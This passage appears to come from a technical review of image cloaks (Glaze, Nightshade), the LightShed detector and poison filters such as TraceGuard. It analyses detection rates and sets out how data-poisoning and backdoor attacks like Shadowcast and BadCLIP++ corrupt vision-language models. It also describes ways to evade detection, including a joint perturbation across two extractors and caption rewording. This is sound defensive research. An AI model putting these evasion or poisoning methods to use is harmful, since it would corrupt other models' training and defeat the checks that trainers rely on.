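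The arithmetic indicates that the Glaze and Nightshade results in the December text come from the same 288 pictures as the results for the mask patterns and the eight strengths. With 48 pictures for each kind of noise, the rates by noise type add up to 174 flagged pictures. The rates by mask pattern and by strength also give 174, and all three sets of figures give an average entropy of about 1.204. The December text, however, describes the Glaze and Nightshade results as detection rates for protected images, consistent across styles and content.

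Protected versions of the nine original pictures couldn't have produced the Nightshade figure, since eight out of nine is 88.9%. The 42 pictures the team collected for the other analyses couldn't have produced it either, since 39 out of 42 is 92.9% and 40 out of 42 is 95.2%. The figures therefore almost certainly describe noise taken from the tools' output, masked, and laid on one picture. Martin and colleagues give no separate detection rate for the pictures they altered with Glaze and Nightshade.

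The 93.8% is consistent with the 99.98% reported in *LightShed*. The published figure is for images that Nightshade had altered in the usual way, while the 93.8% includes pictures with only a tenth of the noise on average. The noise may also have matched the pictures less well. Nightshade computes each perturbation for a particular picture, so if the team took the noise from one picture and added it to another, it no longer followed that picture's edges.

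The 50% for Glaze likewise doesn't mean LightShed misses half of all Glaze-cloaked art. It is only weak evidence that Glaze leaves a fainter trace than Nightshade, because the team don't report how strong either tool's noise was before masking. The perfect score for both tools together may just reflect a larger total perturbation, since using both added more energy in the Fourier plots than either did alone.

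The text puts the entropy of Glaze-derived noise near 2.4 and says LightShed detected it in nearly all cases, but the table gives an entropy of 0.908 and a detection rate of 50%. Only the table's values are consistent with the totals.

### Familiar noise at low strength

At the lowest strength, LightShed flagged 11 of 36 pictures. Each kind of noise accounts for six of the 36. Across all strengths, LightShed caught all 48 pictures with noise from both tools, so six of the 11 were of that kind. It missed only three pictures with Nightshade's noise at any strength, so at least three more of the 11 carried that noise. At most two of the 11 therefore carried plain Gaussian noise, Gaussian noise enlarged twice or Glaze's noise, which together account for 18 of the 36 pictures.

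At a tenth of full opacity, LightShed responded almost only to noise that came at least partly from Nightshade. I would expect this from a network that has learned a tool's texture, but the comparison is weaker evidence of that if Nightshade's noise was stronger to begin with.

### Why LightShed missed coarse noise

Enlarging noise hardly changes its entropy. A patch of four pixels with the values 3, −1, 0 and 5 has an entropy of 2 bits. If software enlarges it four times in each direction by repeating pixels, each value fills 16 of the 64 pixels, and the entropy is still 2 bits. Smoother enlargement would change the entropy somewhat, but not to 0.002, which is the entropy of LightShed's output rather than of the noise itself. The autoencoder left the coarse noise out of its reconstruction, so there was almost nothing in the output to detect, and lowering the threshold would hardly have helped.

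Martin and colleagues attribute the miss to LightShed's training on perturbations like those of Glaze and Nightshade and not on enlarged Gaussian noise. This can only be part of the explanation, because plain Gaussian noise was presumably also absent from the training examples, yet LightShed flagged it 37 times out of 48. The important difference is probably the scale of the texture. Plain noise varies from pixel to pixel, as the tools' perturbations can, while enlarged noise forms blotches several pixels wide that look more like shading or brushwork, which the network learned to leave out.

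The 37 flagged pictures suggest that trainers could get false alarms from LightShed. Gaussian noise doesn't protect images, and Liu and colleagues found that random noise as strong as a protective perturbation did not affect a generator's training. Photographs with film grain or sensor noise have a similar texture, so LightShed might flag some of them. The synthetic tests don't give a false-alarm rate for such photographs, because the test noise may have been stronger than ordinary grain.

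### Whether a coarse cloak could work

LightShed missed the noise, so its output can be almost blank even when a perturbation is present. This doesn't mean an owner can protect a picture with such noise, because Martin and colleagues never trained a generator on the noisy pictures, and random noise makes a poor cloak at any scale.

An owner would need a coarse perturbation that is computed to move the features. The weighted-sum example from the beginning shows roughly how much coarseness reduces the shift. If all the pixels in each 4 × 4 block of a 512 × 512 image must change together, the software can choose the direction of only 49,152 independent changes instead of 786,432. With independent weights, the largest possible shift falls to a quarter, from about 627,000εσ to about 157,000εσ. Random noise, whether fine or coarse, shifts the feature by only about 887εσ.

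By this estimate, a coarse cloak would be weaker than a fine one but not useless. It may be stronger or weaker than estimated against real extractors, because their neighbouring weights are not independent. Its blotches may also be easier to see on flat colours than fine noise, so an owner might have to make them fainter.

Even if a coarse cloak worked, its advantage would last only until a trainer retrained LightShed on the new tool's output. A trainer could also skip detection and try to remove the perturbations directly. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general image-editing models, given a simple text prompt, removed the perturbations of six protection schemes. It is unknown whether this would work on coarse perturbations, and the trainer would have to process every picture, including the clean ones.

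### The 2026 workshop version

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, by Martin, Chan and Ma, is a shorter version of the study published for a 2026 workshop. It prints the same table but no longer describes the results as rates for protected images, and it doesn't mention this change. The paper refers to "Nightshade-derived perturbations" within the tests of masked noise, which supports the reading of the counts given above. It still lists Glaze-derived noise among the kinds with the highest entropy and detection rates.

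The new version also drops the explanation that the enlarged noise lay outside LightShed's training. Its conclusions now apply only to detectors that reconstruct a perturbation and score its entropy. Detectors that use a generator's own features, for example, might respond to different properties.

The main addition is a perturbation that adapts to the picture. The software measures how varied each region is, then puts fine noise in textured areas such as foliage and coarse noise in flat ones such as sky. It also draws new random settings for each image and colour channel, so that different pictures share less of a pattern. The altered picture is

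x + e · D · m

where e is the local entropy of the picture, D the mixture of fine and coarse noise, and m a cloud-like mask.

Martin and colleagues give no figure but report that LightShed detected this perturbation at a level between those for Glaze and Nightshade. They conclude that redistributing entropy is not enough to evade detection. One possible reason the coarse noise didn't help more is that multiplying by e in the formula makes the perturbation weakest in flat areas, where the coarse noise is, so most of what remains is fine noise in textured areas. The team present this perturbation as a probe of the detector and, as with the earlier noise, did not test whether it would protect a picture.

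## Filtering image-caption pairs by several features at once

LightShed needs examples from the tools it detects. A trainer who doesn't know which alteration to expect can instead look for odd relationships across a whole collection of images and captions. *TraceGuard*, a September 2026 paper, presents a filter of the same name that does this and removes suspicious pairs before the final model is trained. The filter doesn't need poisoned examples, a verified clean set or an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

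The method relies on the fact that a few hundred poisoned pairs can outweigh thousands of clean ones only if they push the model in the same direction. An attacker can make each pair look ordinary, but the pairs still have to share something, such as a phrase or a link between one kind of picture and another kind of caption. Filters that use only alignment or only loss score each pair separately, so they don't measure what the pairs share.

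### The six features

TraceGuard runs every image and caption through a fixed copy of CLIP and finds the 10 nearest neighbours of each. It then computes six features for every pair:

- Image-to-text support is the average similarity between the pair's caption and the captions of the 10 most similar images. A low value is suspicious.
- Text-to-image support is the reverse, the average similarity between the pair's image and the images whose captions are most similar. Again, a low value is suspicious.
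- Neighbour disagreement compares the pairs reached by stepping to similar images and then to similar captions with those reached in the opposite order.
- The support gap measures how much less alike a pair and its neighbours are in one medium than in the other.
- Phrase frequency is the share of the collection that contains the most common phrase in the caption.
- Erasure gain measures how much closer the caption moves to the captions of similar images when the software deletes one phrase.

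An attacker might alter a photo of a salad so that CLIP places it among burgers, but keep the caption about salad. A search that starts with similar images then finds burgers and, through them, captions about burgers, while a search that starts with similar captions finds salads. For an unaltered photo of a salad, both searches find salads, so neighbour disagreement is low.

### From rankings to a removal set

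The features have different scales, so the software converts each one to a percentile and uses the percentiles to make five rankings of the image-caption pairs. One ranking uses both support features, one uses neighbour disagreement, and two use the larger of the percentiles for erasure gain and another feature (phrase frequency in one, the support gap in the other). The last uses the highest of all six percentiles. Each pair is scored from 0 to 5 by the number of rankings in which it falls in the top 10%.

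The software next picks the ranking whose top pairs have the highest counts and decides how far down to cut it. It tries eleven shares p, from 1% to 70% of the collection. For each, the contrast c is the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. Among the shares with a contrast of at least 1, the software chooses the one that maximises

p × (c − 2)

The factor p favours larger sets, while subtracting 2 penalises adding low-count pairs to a set. The amount removed therefore depends on the collection rather than on a guess about the poison.

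In a last step, the software may replace this set with an alternative. If many of the suspicious captions share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, one alternative is every pair with that phrase, including pairs below the cut. Another is a small group at the top of a feature's ranking, if a sharp drop follows it. The software removes the qualifying alternative with the greatest contrast, or the original set if no alternative qualifies.

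### Five images and two rankings

The table shows a simplified version with two rankings, in which position 1 is the most suspicious. The count is the number of rankings in which an image is in the top three.

| Image | Position by neighbour disagreement | Position by erasure gain | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad A (poisoned) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Salad B (poisoned) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Dog | 3 | 5 | 1 |
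| Harbour with an odd caption | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The top two images by neighbour disagreement both have a count of 2. The top two by erasure gain, the harbour and Salad A, have counts of 1 and 2, so the software cuts the neighbour-disagreement ranking. With only two rankings, the penalty in this example is 1 instead of 2.

| Images removed | Average count inside | Average count outside | Contrast | p × (contrast − 1) |
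|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20%) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (40%) | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| 3 (60%) | 1.67 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.10 |

Removing two images gives the highest score, so the method removes both salads and keeps the harbour. Averaging the two positions would have tied the harbour with Salad B at 2.5. In the paper's tests on five attacks, averaging all six features left attack success between 24% and 100%, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method when removing the same number of images.

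### Nineteen attacks

The team tested TraceGuard on 19 attacks, using collections of 512 to about 592,000 examples. The sources included the standard captioned-image datasets Conceptual Captions, COCO and Flickr30K. Some attacks made large visible changes or used false captions, but several kept the caption correct.

Of the attacks, Shadowcast is the closest to a cloak because it pairs imperceptibly altered images with correct captions. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) altered pictures of one concept so that their features approached those of another, changing no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. For example, a photo of healthy food acquires features like those of junk food, while its caption still describes healthy food. A vision-language model trained on such pairs describes real junk food as healthy.

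*MP-Nav* (Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) strengthens Shadowcast by choosing concepts and images that are easier to confuse. *BadCLIP++* (2026) adds a QR-style pattern to the image and keeps the original caption. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the caption, but uses an image generator to redraw the most important part of the picture. ToxicTextCLIP attacks through the text instead.

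| Attack | Recall of alignment filter | Recall of VDC | Recall of TraceGuard | Clean pairs TraceGuard removed | Attack success before and after TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 100% | 7.4% | 97.2% → 0.2% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.5% | 94.3% → 0.7% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 100% | 4.7% | 91.4% → 3.2% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 8.0% | 90.0% | 5.8% | 4.4% → 6.8% |
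| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 91.3% | 4.1% | 93.1% → 94.0% |

VDC uses a vision-language model to look for contradictions between a picture and its text. Over all 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. VDC removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones, and the alignment filter removed 36.5% and 4.6%.

A fourth filter, from *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), removed only 7.4% of the poisoned pairs. It also caught only 4.8% of pairs poisoned with an ordinary patch backdoor, the kind of attack it was built to detect, so the settings may not have suited it.

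After training on the filtered data, attack success was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks. The CBV result is weak evidence about the filter, because the attack hardly worked in this test even without a defence, although Guo and colleagues report success rates above 80%. TraceGuard failed to stop ToxicTextCLIP because the few poisoned pairs it missed were enough for the attack to work. Removing every poisoned pair would have cut the attack's success rate to 1.6%.

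Most of the pairs TraceGuard removed were clean. The published rates for BadCLIP++ imply about 300 poisoned pairs in a collection of 100,000, and TraceGuard removed 5,000 to catch them, a precision of 6%.

On Shadowcast, accuracy on clean tasks fell from 90% to 72% after filtering. It fell to 70% when the team removed only the detected poison and kept every clean pair. The loss of clean pairs therefore does not explain all of the damage, and the poisoned pairs had apparently been helping the model with clean tasks.

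### How far the Shadowcast result carries over to style

The alignment filter caught none of the Shadowcast pairs, but TraceGuard, which uses the same kind of network, caught all of them. Neighbour disagreement alone caught 90% at a 5% false positive rate. This is good evidence that comparing pairs with one another can expose a change that can't be seen in any single pair.

This result doesn't show whether TraceGuard can detect style cloaks, because Shadowcast changes a concept and none of the 19 attacks cloaked an artist's style. TraceGuard might also be detecting patterns in the captions. Xu and colleagues had one model describe each picture and another rewrite the description to stress the intended concept, so the poisoned captions resemble each other. Erasure gain, which depends on wording, caught 72% of the pairs by itself. An artist who cloaks a portfolio and keeps the usual titles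 would not create this similarity in the text.

A useful check would pair Shadowcast's captions with unaltered pictures and see whether TraceGuard still removed the pairs. In a related test, the team weakened the attack while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed, and the features moved back towards clean values. This suggests that the strength of the link between the concepts matters, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the pixels from that of the wording.

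Recall on Shadowcast also depends heavily on the choice of CLIP network. It was 2% and 3% with two other versions of CLIP, but 100% with OpenCLIP and SigLIP, though OpenCLIP also removed half of the clean pairs. A trainer who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance which network will detect it.

### False removals and small amounts of poison

TraceGuard also removes clean data. It removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from collections with no poison, and 20% when the team mixed several sources. One source in that mixture lost 41% of its pairs and another less than 6%. If illustrations from a small website were the unusual source in a mixture, TraceGuard might remove many of them too.

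The overlap between rankings may contribute to these errors. Three of the five rankings use erasure gain, so one extreme value alone can give a clean pair a count of 3.

In a separate experiment, the team varied the share of pairs poisoned with BadCLIP++. At 20%, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the collection, including all of the poison. At every tested share between zero and 5%, it caught none. This is hard to reconcile with the main test, in which poison made up only about 0.3% of the pairs. The second experiment probably used much smaller collections, so the number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share.

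### ASSET and BYE

One of two other filters that the paper discusses but doesn't test is *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which starts with a small set of images known to be clean. It trains a network to lower its loss on that set while raising the same loss on the whole suspect collection. The two effects roughly cancel for clean images, but only the second applies to poisoned images, so their loss ends up high. ASSET sets the cut-off from the data.

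ASSET was the only one of eight methods to detect a clean-label attack with imperceptible noise. That makes it a promising comparison for cloaks, but Pan and colleagues did not consider models trained on image-caption pairs. ASSET also needs clean images to start from, as does the outlier detector for Glaze.

BYE, from *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025), needs no clean set, but the trainer has to fine-tune the model on the suspect data first. BYE then computes the entropy of the model's attention over each picture. A small patch trigger draws most of the attention to one spot, which lowers the entropy. *TCAP* (2026) argues that triggers of other shapes don't lower it significantly. A cloak covers most of the picture, so BYE would probably miss it.

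### When two feature extractors disagree

A cloak computed against one feature extractor may barely affect another. In principle, a trainer could use that difference as a sign of tampering. Two extractors produce different lists of numbers, so the trainer can't subtract one from the other, but can compare each image's neighbours:

disagreement = 1 − (neighbours found by both extractors) / k

Suppose the two extractors have an average of 6 out of 10 neighbours in common for clean images, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A Nightshade picture of a dog might have cats as neighbours in the generator's latent space and dogs in the other extractor's space. With no neighbours in common, it would be 4 standard deviations below average. A style cloak that moved a painting only part of the way toward another style might still leave 4 common neighbours, which is within the normal range.

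The sign could also disappear if an artist cloaked a whole portfolio towards one style, because the works would move together and remain each other's neighbours in both spaces.

No one appears to have tested filtering by several features at once on cloaked art. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) has the closest measurement, from running 15 pairs of clean and altered images through five encoders. The alterations moved the embeddings of DINOv2, a network trained without captions, by an average cosine distance of 0.13 to 0.18, and those of one version of CLIP by only about 0.05. The same perturbation can therefore affect encoders quite differently, but this experiment compared each altered image with its original, which a trainer doesn't have.

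*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP to detect images altered to fool some other classifier, and it doesn't need the original images. It compares each image with a small set of captions. This works because the perturbation shifts CLIP's features too, whereas the neighbour test works only if the perturbation leaves the second extractor's features unchanged. The method checks images given to a trained model, not training data.

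### A perturbation aimed at both

An image owner who expects this test can include both extractors, Φ₁ and Φ₂, in the search:

minimise ‖Φ₁(x + δ) − Φ₁(y)‖² + λ‖Φ₂(x + δ) − Φ₂(y)‖², subject to size(δ) ≤ p

The weight λ sets how much the second extractor counts. If the search succeeds, both extractors place the image near the same target, so its neighbours agree again.

The weighted-sum example gives a rough estimate of how much less a perturbation moves each feature when it targets two at once. If the features' weights are unrelated, a perturbation that follows the sign of the summed weights moves each feature about 71% as far (1/√2) as one aimed at that feature alone.

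Wu and colleagues' mislabelled images mostly got past the alignment filter once the search also rewarded CLIP similarity, which is some evidence that a joint search works against real networks. An attacker may not need the second network, because poisoned images that Xu and colleagues computed on two vision-language models generally still worked, though less well, against a third with a different image encoder.

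*TraceGuard* reports a larger loss of attack success when poisoned images are altered to restore agreement between image and text neighbours. For MP-Nav, the detector's recall fell to 75%, but the attack's success without any filter also fell, from 94% to 4%. The search for these alterations ran for only 40 steps, compared with 2,000 in *Shadowcast*, so a longer one might have preserved more of the attack. For a text-guided backdoor, changing only the wording worked better against the detector. Two alternative phrasings reduced recall from 100% to 13% and left the attack about as strong.

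A trainer who picks a new extractor after the images are online may still detect the disagreement, unless the perturbation transfers to that extractor.

### A general forgery detector

Trainers could also try detectors made for doctored photographs. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, tested one called TruFor, which blocked only 7 of 180 manipulated images (3.89%). The average score was 0.11, far below the threshold of 0.5.

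Unlike cloaks, these images contained visible local changes made by an image-editing model, such as a different colour or a different number of objects. They also differed from cloaks in poisoning a retrieval system, which looks up pictures to answer questions, rather than a training set. Liang and colleagues give no false positive rate for TruFor on the clean originals, so the 7 detections may be no better than chance.
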